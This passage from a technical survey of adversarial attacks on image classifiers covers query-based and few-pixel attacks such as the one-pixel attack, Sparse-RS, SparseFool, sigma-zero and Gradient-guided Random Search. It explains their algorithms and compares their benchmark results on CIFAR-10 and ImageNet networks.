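| NES | All scores | Random target | l-infinity, limit 0.05 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% | Inception-v3 |
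| Ilyas and colleagues, partial information | Top score | Random target | l-infinity, limit 0.05 | Median 49,624 | 93.6% | Inception-v3 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | Top label | Random target | l-infinity, limit 0.05 | Median 2.7 million | 90% | Inception-v3 |
| SimBA | All scores | Random target | l2, mean 9.53 | Mean 7,899 | 100% | ResNet-50 |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Random target | l2, median 40.92 | 20,000 | No limit set | ResNet-50 |
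| HopSkipJump | Top label | Random target | l2, median 10.95 | 20,000 | No limit set | ResNet-50 |
| GuidedRay | Top label | Random target | l-infinity, limit 0.2 | Up to 5,000 | 40.2% | DenseNet-121 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | l-infinity, limit 0.05 | Mean 221 | 99.6% | Inception-v3 |
| SimBA with OTS | All scores | Any wrong label | l-infinity, limit 0.03 | Up to 10,000 iterations | 70% | ResNet-50 |

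The success column is a poor basis for ranking the attacks because the test conditions differed. For untargeted SimBA on ImageNet, Guo and colleagues reported 98.6% success on ResNet-50, allowing up to 10,000 iterations of changes to the image. Krone and colleagues measured 84.8% on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.05, and Tariolle and Yger measured 43% on ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.03.

Query counts are also hard to compare across papers. Some papers report means and others medians. They usually include only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on difficult images appears to need fewer queries. SimBA can also use two queries per iteration, while Square Attack uses one.

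Attacks compared by query count may also have different resources. Suya and colleagues re-examined a paper in which ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models, needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack, which had no substitutes, needed 2,317. When they first tried transfer attacks from the same four models and ran Square Attack only on the images where those failed, the average fell to 117.

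More information doesn't guarantee a better attack either. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, and it clearly beat the partial-information attack from 2018, so random search again did better than gradient estimation. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than both. Nobody seems to have found a good way to use a single score, although it must contain some useful information, since with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack they cite succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that use all the scores almost never fail.

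The remedy is to rerun attacks under the same conditions, and Suya and colleagues have released a shared code base for this. Most of the reruns described here come from people presenting a new attack, who have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. Krone and colleagues, for example, tuned RIBA on the CIFAR-10 network where it most clearly beat Square Attack, and ran the other attacks with their suggested settings. Suya and colleagues also recommend reporting computing time alongside queries, because attacks can rank differently by time than by queries. RIBA makes 160 training updates for every query, and a query count leaves out that computation.

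## Few-pixel attacks without gradients

JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack need gradients, and most gradient-free attacks change nearly every pixel. In December 2016, eight months before ZOO, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) described an attack that changes only a few pixels and uses only the network's outputs. It didn't aim for a chosen label. A year later, the one-pixel attack could do that too.

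### Critical pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. They also define k-misclassification, in which the true label isn't among the network's k highest-scoring classes. Ordinary misclassification is the case k = 1, and larger values of k are stricter. If a photograph of a cat scores 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for fox and 0.2 for cat, the network 2-misclassifies it but doesn't 3-misclassify it.

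To see how common critical pixels are, they picked pixels at random and tested each one separately, which requires only the predicted label. Their networks took normalised images as input, so colour values could be negative or positive. The test kept the sign of each colour value in the pixel and replaced its size with a number p, set to 1, 5, 10 or 100. Even with p = 1, altering a single pixel could change the predicted label from automobile to truck or from cat to dog. With p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels they tested in CIFAR-10 images were critical.

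No real picture contains such values. If normalised values run from −2 to 2, a value of 100 is 50 times as extreme as the brightest white. The 80% therefore measures how a network reacts to an impossible input. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan pointed out this flaw and designed their second attack to avoid it.

Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST digits, where most pixels are background, and in STL-10, a collection of 96 × 96 photographs. The ImageNet experiments changed random sets of 50 pixels instead of single pixels.

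### The greedy local search

The second attack searches for a small set of pixels whose final values are all valid. It needs the true label's probability and the ranking of the classes.

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random as candidates.
2. Set each candidate to ±p in turn, as in the random test, and record the true label's probability.
3. Choose the five pixels that lower this probability most.
4. Multiply their colour values by 1.5. If a value leaves the valid range, wrap it round to the other end.
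5. Stop if the true label has dropped out of the top k. Otherwise, take the pixels in a small square around each of the five as the new candidates and go back to step 2.

If the range is −2 to 2, a value of 1.6 becomes 2.4 in step 4 and then wraps round to −1.6, so a bright pixel turns dark. A value of 0.2 only becomes 0.3. The attack runs for at most 150 rounds and leaves a pixel alone for 30 rounds after changing it. (The printed pseudocode sorts the probabilities the wrong way round, which would pick the least useful pixels, but the explanation in words is clear.)

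The attack ranks pixels by one change and then applies a different one, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Because p has no limit, the test values in step 2 can still lie outside the valid range, so an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files would have to restrict p. The search also takes many queries, about 5,000 in the first round on a 224 × 224 photograph and up to 500 in each later round.

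The table shows the results for k = 1. The first four rows are for Network in Network, a small convolutional network. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Images | Error before | Error after | Correct images broken | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 91.4% | 91% | 2.24% (18) |
| SVHN | 9.7% | 97.1% | 97% | 4.51% (46) |
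| CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 97.6% | 97% | 3.75% (38) |
| STL-10 | 29.8% | 58.2% | 40% | 1.20% (111) |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 0.43% (216) |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 0.55% (276) |

On ImageNet the attack changed about half a percent of the pixels. VGG-19 already misclassified 46.4% of the photographs before they were altered, and the attack made it misclassify fewer than half of the rest, so the error rate after the attack overstates the attack's strength.

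Pushing the true label further down the ranking was harder. On a CIFAR-10 network, the attack pushed the true label out of the top k for 97.9% of images when k = 1 but for 60.0% when k = 4, and the share of pixels it changed rose from 3.2% to 7.3%.

The search recovers some of the information a gradient would provide, although it never computes one. On ImageNet, the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients included 23% of the pixels that the attack chose. The attack is untargeted because it only lowers the true label's probability.

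### The one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai limit the attacker to changing a single pixel. Their attack can target a chosen label by maximizing the probability the classifier assigns to it. They describe each possible change with five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour, and search using differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates at once.

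1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each one, make a child from three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c by computing a + 0.5 × (b − c) for all five numbers.
3. Submit the image with the child's change. If the target's probability is higher than with the parent's change, the child replaces the parent.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, or until the target's probability passes 50%.

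If a, b and c have horizontal positions 10, 20 and 14 and red values 200, 100 and 160, the child has position 13 and red value 170. (The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign between b and c, but the usual formula subtracts c from b.) The steps are long while the candidates are spread out and get shorter as the candidates gather around a promising pixel. A full run takes about 40,000 queries.

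In the best-known result, Su and colleagues changed the predicted labels of 68% of CIFAR-10 images by altering one pixel in each. This is the average untargeted success rate over three networks on Kaggle's version of the test set. They also report results on the original test set.

| Network | Kaggle, chosen label | Kaggle, any wrong label | Original, chosen label | Original, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
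| All-convolutional | 19.8% | 68.7% | 3.6% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 23.2% | 72.9% | 4.9% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16 | 17.1% | 63.5% | 6.0% | 31.4% |

On the original images, the average success rate falls to 30% for any wrong label and 5% for a chosen one. The Kaggle set includes blurred and rotated images and some with random bad pixels, and the networks were less sure about them. Su and colleagues also attacked Kaggle images that the network had misclassified, treating its prediction as the true label. On the original set they attacked only correctly classified images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later analysis, also used only correctly classified images.

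The smaller search used for the targeted runs on the original set, with 300 candidates and 50 generations, doesn't explain the drop. When Su and colleagues counted an image as successfully attacked if any of its nine targeted runs succeeded, the rates were 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%, close to those of the separate untargeted runs.

The networks were also weak. The three CIFAR-10 networks were 85% to 88% accurate on the Kaggle images. For ImageNet, Su and colleagues used AlexNet, which was then five years old and 57% accurate. Untargeted one-pixel attacks changed its prediction on 16% of 150 photographs (about 24), and the wrong class it predicted had an average score of only 23%.

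A single pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.002% of a photograph at AlexNet's resolution. The photograph has 50 times as many positions to try, but the search used the same number of candidates and generations for both, so a longer search might have found more critical pixels. The effect of image size on the 16% result therefore can't be separated from the effects of the network and the search.

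Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours in the Kaggle images. This changed the label on 50%, 42% and 16% of images for the three networks. Much of the attack's success on the first two networks therefore came from how common pixels that could change the label were. The exact benefit of differential evolution is uncertain, because the paper gives the random search's budget as 100 attempts per image in one sentence and 80,000 evaluations in another.

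Attacks succeeded much more often when they could change more pixels. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels produced the chosen label 41% of the time and changing five did so 44% of the time, though apparently on different networks. Using more pixels can also make each change fainter. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changed five pixels by an average of 19 brightness levels per colour channel, while the single-pixel attacks in the Kaggle tests changed the pixel by 123 to 145.

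### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein replaced evolutionary search with a systematic test of every pixel. Their attack, CornerSearch, tries eight colours per pixel, the corners of the RGB colour cube, where red, green and blue are each fully off or fully on. For grey images it tries only black and white.

1. Submit every one-pixel change, and stop if any of them changes the label.
2. For each wrong class, rank the changes by how far they leave that class's logit ahead of the original's, or how little behind. Make one more ranking using whichever wrong class is strongest.
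3. Starting with k = 2, draw k changes at random from the top 100 of a ranking, favouring those near the top, and apply them together. Do this 1,000 times for each ranking.
4. If the label still hasn't changed, increase k by one and repeat step 3, up to a limit of 50 pixels.

The attack is 199 times as likely to draw the first change in a ranking as the hundredth. Unlike JSMA, which builds on its earlier choices, it draws each combination independently, so the attacker can test many in parallel. But the rankings are based on each pixel's effect alone, so pixels that work only as a pair may rank too low to be drawn.

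Trying each of the eight extreme colours at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, which test all nine wrong labels at once. The one-pixel attack used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the Kaggle images. Its differential evolution search can also try colours between the extremes, but trying every pixel is a reasonable alternative for an image this small.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with the local search from 2016 on a retrained network with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch needed 2.8 pixels on average, compared with 38.4 for the local search. On MNIST, it needed 9.2, compared with 17.6. It also succeeded slightly more often. On 89 photographs from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch succeeded 93% of the time and changed a median of 50 pixels, half as many as SparseFool, but took about 55 times as long.

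The number of queries grows with the size of the image. On a 224 × 224 photograph, step 1 alone takes 401,408 queries, which would cost about $960 at Clarifai's price. CornerSearch also stops at any wrong label. When Croce and colleagues later gave it random target labels on ImageNet, with 150 pixels and about 450,000 queries, it produced the target label only 2% to 3% of the time.

### Sparse-RS

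Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues published in 2020, is a random-search attack with a fixed budget, like Square Attack, but its budget is a number of pixels, k. It doesn't start by testing every pixel.

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each one a random corner colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours and change the same number of new pixels instead, again in random corner colours.
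3. Submit the image. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the attack goes on.

With a budget of 50 pixels, an untargeted attack starts by swapping about eight pixels at a time and ends by swapping one. The loss is the margin for untargeted attacks and the target class's cross-entropy for targeted ones. The attack always uses its full pixel budget.

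The table gives results for ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The query counts include failed attacks, which used the full limit of 10,000 queries when the goal was any wrong label, or 100,000 when the goal was a randomly chosen label.

| Network | Goal | Pixels | Success | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
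| VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | Random target | 150 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| ResNet-50 | Random target | 150 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

An attacker who sees only scores can choose the label of a large photograph by changing 0.3% of its pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attack, with full access to a different network, Inception-v3, needed to change 0.46% on average for a random target. With 150 pixels, reaching a chosen label still took 58 times as many queries as reaching any wrong label on VGG-16, and 40 times as many on ResNet-50.

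Other attacks did much worse on the same targeted task. A white-box version of PGD with a limit on changed pixels succeeded on 63% of targets on VGG-16 and 68% on ResNet-50. With gradients estimated from scores, it succeeded on about 1% or less.

Gradients still helped when attacks were limited by the number of channel values they could change instead of the number of pixels. With a limit of 150 values, Sparse-RS reached 91% of targets on VGG-16 and 80% on ResNet-50, while Matyasko and Chau's white-box attack reached 93% and 94%.

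Sparse-RS also shows that few-pixel attacks work on more than the weak networks of 2017. In tests from November 2026, it reduced a standard ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.8% by changing five pixels per image.

### Why keeping only improvements matters

Sparse-RS chooses both pixels and colours at random, yet it often beats attacks that use gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces Gradient-guided Random Search, explains part of the reason with a simple additive model. In the model, an image has 1,024 pixels, and the attacker changes 20 at a time. Fifty pixels are helpful, meaning that each lowers the margin by the same amount, and the rest have no effect. The attack succeeds once at least ten of the 20 changed pixels are helpful.

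Suppose first that the attacker accepts every new set and that the gradients say nothing about which pixels are helpful. Each set is then no better than a random draw, which contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains ten is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to pick ten of the 20 places. The attacker can therefore expect at most one success in about 70 million steps.

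Now suppose the attacker swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, so the set never loses a helpful pixel without gaining another. If it already has j helpful pixels, a swap improves it by removing one of the 20 − j useless pixels and adding one of the 50 − j helpful ones among the 1,004 outside. The average wait for such a swap is

20 × 1,004 / ((20 − j)(50 − j)) steps

The wait is about 20 steps for the first helpful pixel and 45 for the tenth. All ten take about 300 steps in total, even though the attacker still picks every pixel at random. Croce and colleagues had derived essentially the same formula for a linear classifier.

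The model assumes that every pixel gets its best colour. If a helpful pixel works in only one of the eight corner colours and the attacker picks colours at random, the search takes about eight times as long, or 2,400 steps. The model also leaves out pixels that work only in pairs, which is a more serious limitation. Sparse-RS has some chance of finding such pairs early in the search, when it swaps several pixels at once.

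The figure of 70 million also applies only when the gradient is useless, so it doesn't predict how a gradient attack performs on an ordinary network. But rejecting bad moves does help. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* removed this rule from its attack, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images.

### Strokes and segmentation

Two attacks from 2026 apply similar searches to looser versions of the problem. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin coloured rectangles on the image, keeping the best of 25 random strokes each time, and later redraws them one by one if that improves the score. With a nominal 2% of the image covered and up to 10,000 queries, it reached randomly chosen target classes on 43% of images for ResNet-50 and 80% for VGG-16. A single image can exceed 2%, because the attack stops adding strokes only when the average coverage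 of a whole batch reaches that level. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) attacks segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene as road, car, sky and so on, using only those labels. It still counts changed pixels, but it tries to make as many labels as possible wrong, so there is no single point at which it succeeds and no minimum number of pixels to find. It changed about 2% to 4% of the pixels within roughly 1,000 queries, around ten times the share that Sparse-RS needed to force a chosen label on a photograph.

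## Later gradient-based few-pixel attacks

Sparse-RS often beats white-box attacks at fooling a classifier by changing only a few pixels, although it never computes a gradient. An attacker with the model's weights should be able to do better, but the number of changed pixels gives no useful gradient, because it stays the same until a pixel's change shrinks to exactly zero. White-box attacks since SparseFool have got around this by minimising the l1 distance instead, by fixing the number of pixels in advance, or by replacing the count with a smooth function. The newest, from November 2026, is a random search like Sparse-RS that uses the gradient to propose changes.

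### SparseFool and the l1 distance

SparseFool relies on the fact that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to an image. Modas and colleagues find a sparse change in four steps:

1. Run DeepFool, the l2 attack mentioned earlier, to find a point just across the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient of the gap between the two classes' logits at that point, and treat the boundary as a flat plane at right angles to it.
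3. Take the colour value with the largest gradient and change it by as much as it takes to reach the plane. If it hits the end of its range first, leave it there and move on to the value with the next largest gradient.
4. If the image has reached the plane but kept its label, start again from step 1 with the new image.

The attack keeps values within the valid range throughout, so it avoids the clipping that ruined the plain l1 attack. But it ranks values by gradient alone, without accounting for how far each can move, so in the earlier six-pixel example it would change five pixels instead of one.

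Because real boundaries curve, Modas and colleagues aim at a plane somewhat beyond the boundary. Aiming farther beyond it makes the attack faster and more reliable but changes more pixels. On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed the label of every image, altering a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the one-pixel attack, with a pixel budget that grew until it succeeded, changed far fewer pixels than SparseFool (0.15% against 1.07%) but took 300 times as long. SparseFool could target a chosen label by using a targeted version of DeepFool in step 1, but the experiments were all untargeted.

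Minimising l1 doesn't always give the sparsest result. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine types of network on four datasets under p-norms from p = 1 to p = 2. For each norm they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value. They then measured how concentrated the change was in a few values, using two measures that gave little weight to tiny changes elsewhere. Concentration peaked near p = 1.3 on both measures, and on adversarially trained networks this peak was the highest in the range.

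The choice of attack algorithm explains part of this. Duhme and colleagues used l1-APGD at p = 1 and AFW for every larger p. Their text is inconsistent about which is sparser, but by their count, AFW at p = 1.01 changed fewer pixels than l1-APGD on most networks. The sparsity of an "l1 attack" therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the norm.

### Fixing the number of pixels

Croce and Hein's PGD0 adapts PGD to a budget of k pixels. Each step moves all the colour values along the gradient, then replaces the result with the closest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. This projection is easy to compute even though the allowed images don't form a convex set. PGD0 clips every value to the valid range, then keeps the changes to the k pixels where keeping the change, rather than restoring the original pixel, most reduces the distance to the result of the gradient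 step.

Suppose k is 1, and a gradient step takes pixel A from 0.9 to 1.5 and pixel B from 0.2 to 0.6. Pixel A moved further, but clipping brings it back to 1.0. Resetting A to 0.9 would leave it at a squared distance of 0.36 from 1.5, while keeping the clipped value leaves 0.25, a reduction of 0.11. For B, the squared distances are 0.16 and 0, a reduction of 0.16, so PGD0 keeps the change to B.

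PGD0 is fast, and with 20 steps and ten random starts it beat every other attack in Croce and Hein's MNIST test at budgets of four pixels or more. Its weakness is that the projection resets every pixel outside the chosen k, so a new pixel can join the k only if a single step changes it enough.

Sparse-PGD, which Zhong, Huang and Liu introduced in 2024, removes this restriction by separating the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. Every pixel has a colour change and a score. The k pixels with the highest scores form a mask, and the attack applies only their colour changes. Because the scores are continuous, a pixel outside the mask can gain enough score over many steps to enter it. The attack alternates between gradient steps on the scores and on the colours, and draws a new mask when progress stalls. The "projected" variant updates only the colours of pixels in the mask, while the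 "unprojected" variant updates the others too, so a pixel that enters the mask already has an updated colour. Which variant is stronger depends on the network.

### A smooth version of the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a function that has a useful gradient:

l̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Here δᵢ is the change to colour value i. A large change contributes nearly 1 to the sum and a tiny one nearly 0. The table shows the calculation for three values.

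| Change | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 0.474 | 16.6 |
| 0.003 | 0.009 | 5.9 |

The sum is 1.47, although the true count is 3, but the function's slopes matter more than its value. Minimising it hardly affects the large change but pushes the two small ones strongly towards zero, whereas minimising l1 would push all three equally hard.

The attack, also called σ-zero, minimises

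loss(x + δ) + l̂₀(δ)/d

where d is the number of colour values. The loss is the original class's lead over its strongest rival, cut off at zero, plus 1 for as long as the label is still correct. Once the label changes, the loss is zero and only the count is left to reduce. The attack therefore needs no search over a weight like Carlini and Wagner's c.

Gradient steps rarely bring a change to exactly zero, so σ-zero also deletes every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the image is misclassified and falls slightly when it isn't. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the image's 3,072 colour values, but without the deletions it changed about 3,000.

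Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero for 1,000 steps per image. On an undefended ImageNet network, it had to change a median of five colour values to cause a misclassification. The next-best attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies, had to change seven and took almost 200 times as long. σ-zero also beat PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons at fixed budgets.

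### Counting regions instead of pixels

Heshmati and colleagues use another smooth count in their attack ATOS, but they can apply it to groups of values. Each group contributes

1 − exp(−s / 2σ²)

where s is the sum of the squared changes within the group. The contribution is 0 for an untouched group and close to 1 once anything in it has changed noticeably. The attack starts with a large σ, which makes the function behave like the squared l2 distance, and reduces it in stages until it resembles a count.

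If each pixel is its own group, ATOS changes scattered pixels. If the groups are overlapping square windows, the changes cluster, because changing another pixel in a window that already counts as changed adds almost nothing to the number of changed groups. Clustered attacks need more pixels; on an ImageNet ResNet-152, for example, ATOS could produce any wrong label with 98 scattered pixels or 666 clustered ones.

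These experiments also include targeted attacks, which are rare in the newer white-box work. To make the ResNet-152 predict its least likely label, ATOS changed 396 scattered pixels and PGD0 changed 2,496. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack needed 5,200 for the same kind of target on Inception-v3, so ATOS is probably far better, though the networks differ. Heshmati and colleagues say that ATOS nearly always changes the fewest pixels. An exception in their table is causing any wrong label on a vision transformer, for which ATOS needed 211 pixels, PGD0 170 and an attack called GSA-SCAD 142.

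The clustered version is more useful for seeing what a network responds to. On two defended networks, the altered regions looked like parts of the new class, although Heshmati and colleagues show this for only two photographs.

### Why two tests can rank the same attacks differently

SparseFool and σ-zero are minimum-norm attacks, while PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS work within a fixed pixel budget. The two kinds are hard to compare because the result depends on whether one reports the mean, the median or the success rate at a given budget. Suppose attack A needs 10, 22 and 22 pixels to fool the classifier on three images, and attack B needs 19, 19 and 100. A has the lower mean (18 against 46), but B has the lower median (19 against 22). With a budget of 20 pixels, A succeeds on one image and B on two. With a budget of 25, A succeeds on all three and B on two.

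In Croce and Hein's ImageNet experiments, SparseFool, which had no limit on pixels, succeeded on 100% of images, and CornerSearch, which could change up to 1,000 pixels, succeeded on 93%. But when both were limited to 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% and SparseFool on 49.4%.

A larger reversal happened to σ-zero. In tests from November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave each attack 20 pixels on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the images correctly classified, while the better of the two Sparse-PGD variants left 6% to 15%. Several differences between the tests could explain this:

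- Cinà and colleagues counted colour values, and the later test counted pixels. Twenty pixels contain 60 colour values, but σ-zero gains nothing from using all three channels of a pixel it has already changed.
- The later test allowed 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, and 10,000 queries for Sparse-RS instead of 2,000, which gave the slower searches time to catch up.
- A fixed-budget attack spends its whole run on the budget under test, whereas σ-zero doesn't know what the budget is.

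σ-zero did much better on ImageNet. With 50 pixels, it beat every fixed-budget rival from its own 2025 comparison on two of the four defended networks.

### An ensemble of three attacks

No single attack is best on every network, so Zhong, Huang and Liu combined three into sparse-AutoAttack, named after AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for other distances. It succeeds on an image if any of the three (projected Sparse-PGD, unprojected Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS) does. The robust accuracy measured with it is therefore never higher than that measured with the strongest of the three alone.

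The ensemble's drawback is its computing time. If a forward pass takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, a Sparse-PGD step takes three units and a Sparse-RS query takes one. Running all three members for 10,000 steps takes seven units per step. The total is usually lower because each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

### How far to trust a gradient

Of the two kinds of attack in the ensemble, Sparse-PGD follows the gradient even when a step weakens the attack, while Sparse-RS keeps only changes that help but picks candidates at random. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two in a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). The paper first examines how badly a gradient can mispredict the effect of changing a whole pixel.

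Let gᵢ be the gradient of the margin at pixel i, with one entry for each of the C colour channels, and let v be the change to those channels. The margin here is the original class's lead, so the attack wants to lower it. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by gᵢ·v. The true change Δm satisfies

|Δm − gᵢ·v| ≤ λᵢC/2

where λᵢ is the fastest rate at which the gradient itself can change as pixel i changes. The proof follows the pixel from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient can have drifted by at most λᵢt‖v‖. Adding up the effect of this drift along the path gives an error of at most λᵢ‖v‖²/2, and ‖v‖² can't exceed C because no channel can change by more than 1.

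If a greyscale pixel with a gradient of −0.5 is turned from black to white, the predicted change in the margin is −0.5. If λ is 0.4, the error is at most 0.2, so the margin must fall by at least 0.3. If λ is 2, the error can be as large as 1, and the margin might rise by as much as 0.5. If an attack shifts the same pixel by only 0.03, the predicted change is −0.015. Even with λ = 2, the error is then at most 0.0009, which is too small to stop the margin from falling.

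Nobody knows λ for a real network, so the paper measures the errors directly. It runs a trial search, pauses it, tries every possible single-pixel addition and removal, and compares their true effects with the predicted ones. The measurements lead to five rules.

1. **Accept a change only if the true loss improves.** On the nine RobustBench networks, predicted and true effects of adding a pixel had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04.
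2. **Follow the gradient loosely when adding pixels.** GRS draws a pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its predicted benefit in standard deviations above the average and T is a "temperature". With T = 4, a pixel at z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely as an average one; with T = 1 it would be 55 times as likely. GRS uses 4, because the top of the ranking is unreliable. On two defended ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that the most promising 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 each. On average they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
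3. **Follow the gradient more closely when removing pixels.** On the four defended ImageNet networks, the predicted and true rankings of removals had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. GRS therefore uses T = 1 here.
4. **Choose a new pixel's colour from the gradient's signs.** Each channel goes fully on or fully off, whichever should lower the margin, and GRS doesn't adjust it afterwards. This picked the best of the eight extreme colours 26% to 36% of the time on the RobustBench networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, against 12.5% by chance.
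5. **Don't propose a pixel again until the search has accepted a change.** Until then the gradient stays the same, and the search would keep returning to the same few favourites.

GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours. Early steps swap most of these pixels, and later steps swap progressively fewer, as in Sparse-RS. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which together count as three units.

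### What the tests found

The main tests covered 13 combinations of network and budget on CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels, for 18 settings in total. Each attack had 10,000 steps or queries. GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it in 17 settings, and significantly stronger in eight. It used three units per step, compared with up to seven for the ensemble.

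The table gives robust accuracy on some of them, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows the result for the better variant on each network.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l-infinity attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 23.7% |
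| CIFAR-10, trained on l2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet, defended ResNet-50 (Wong) | 50 | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 29.7% |
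| ImageNet, defended transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% |

The two networks trained on Sparse-PGD show why a tester shouldn't rely on one gradient attack. The two Sparse-PGD variants failed to break 75% to 84% of the images, while Sparse-RS failed on 35% to 61%. On these networks the gradient is misleading for choosing pixels, since its rankings correlate negatively with the pixels' true effects. Yet GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, and it was weaker without the gradient. The paper does not explain why.

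The ensemble was clearly stronger on one network, which Sehwag and colleagues had trained on l2 attacks. On that network it broke 50 images that GRS missed, while GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. The ensemble was also significantly stronger on the undefended ResNet-50 when the budget rose to 100 pixels, though both attacks then broke nearly everything.

The ensemble is still useful even where GRS beats it. On the ImageNet transformer, GRS alone left 26.4% of images unbroken and the two together left 23.4%, so a tester who wants the lowest possible estimate of robust accuracy needs both.

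The speed advantage depends on the network. GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the ensemble's members on CIFAR-10, but in that timing every member attacked every image, which doesn't normally happen in the ensemble. When the first attack succeeds on most images, the other two add little running time. GRS was never weaker than Sparse-RS in the main tests, but its 10,000 steps took three times as much computation as Sparse-RS's 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS might close part of the gap with 30,000 queries.

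GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS in black-box attacks. It was also tested only on untargeted attacks. A small change to the program would make it lower a target class's margin instead, but its rules come from measurements of the untargeted margin, and the gradient may be more or less reliable for a distant target.

### Sparse changes transfer poorly

An attacker without access to the victim model's gradients could compute a sparse change on a substitute model, but few of these changes transfer. When Modas and colleagues tried SparseFool's ImageNet examples on other networks, the examples changed the label for only 8% to 28% of the images.

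Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, tested PGD0, Sparse-PGD, SparseFool and GreedyFool with a ResNet-50 as the substitute. All four succeeded against the ResNet-50 itself on nearly 100% of images. The highest average success rate among them was 20.3% on five other convolutional networks and 6.9% on five transformers. The attacks changed 10% to 13% of the pixels by up to 10 brightness levels. That is at least 5,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, too many to count as a few-pixel attack.

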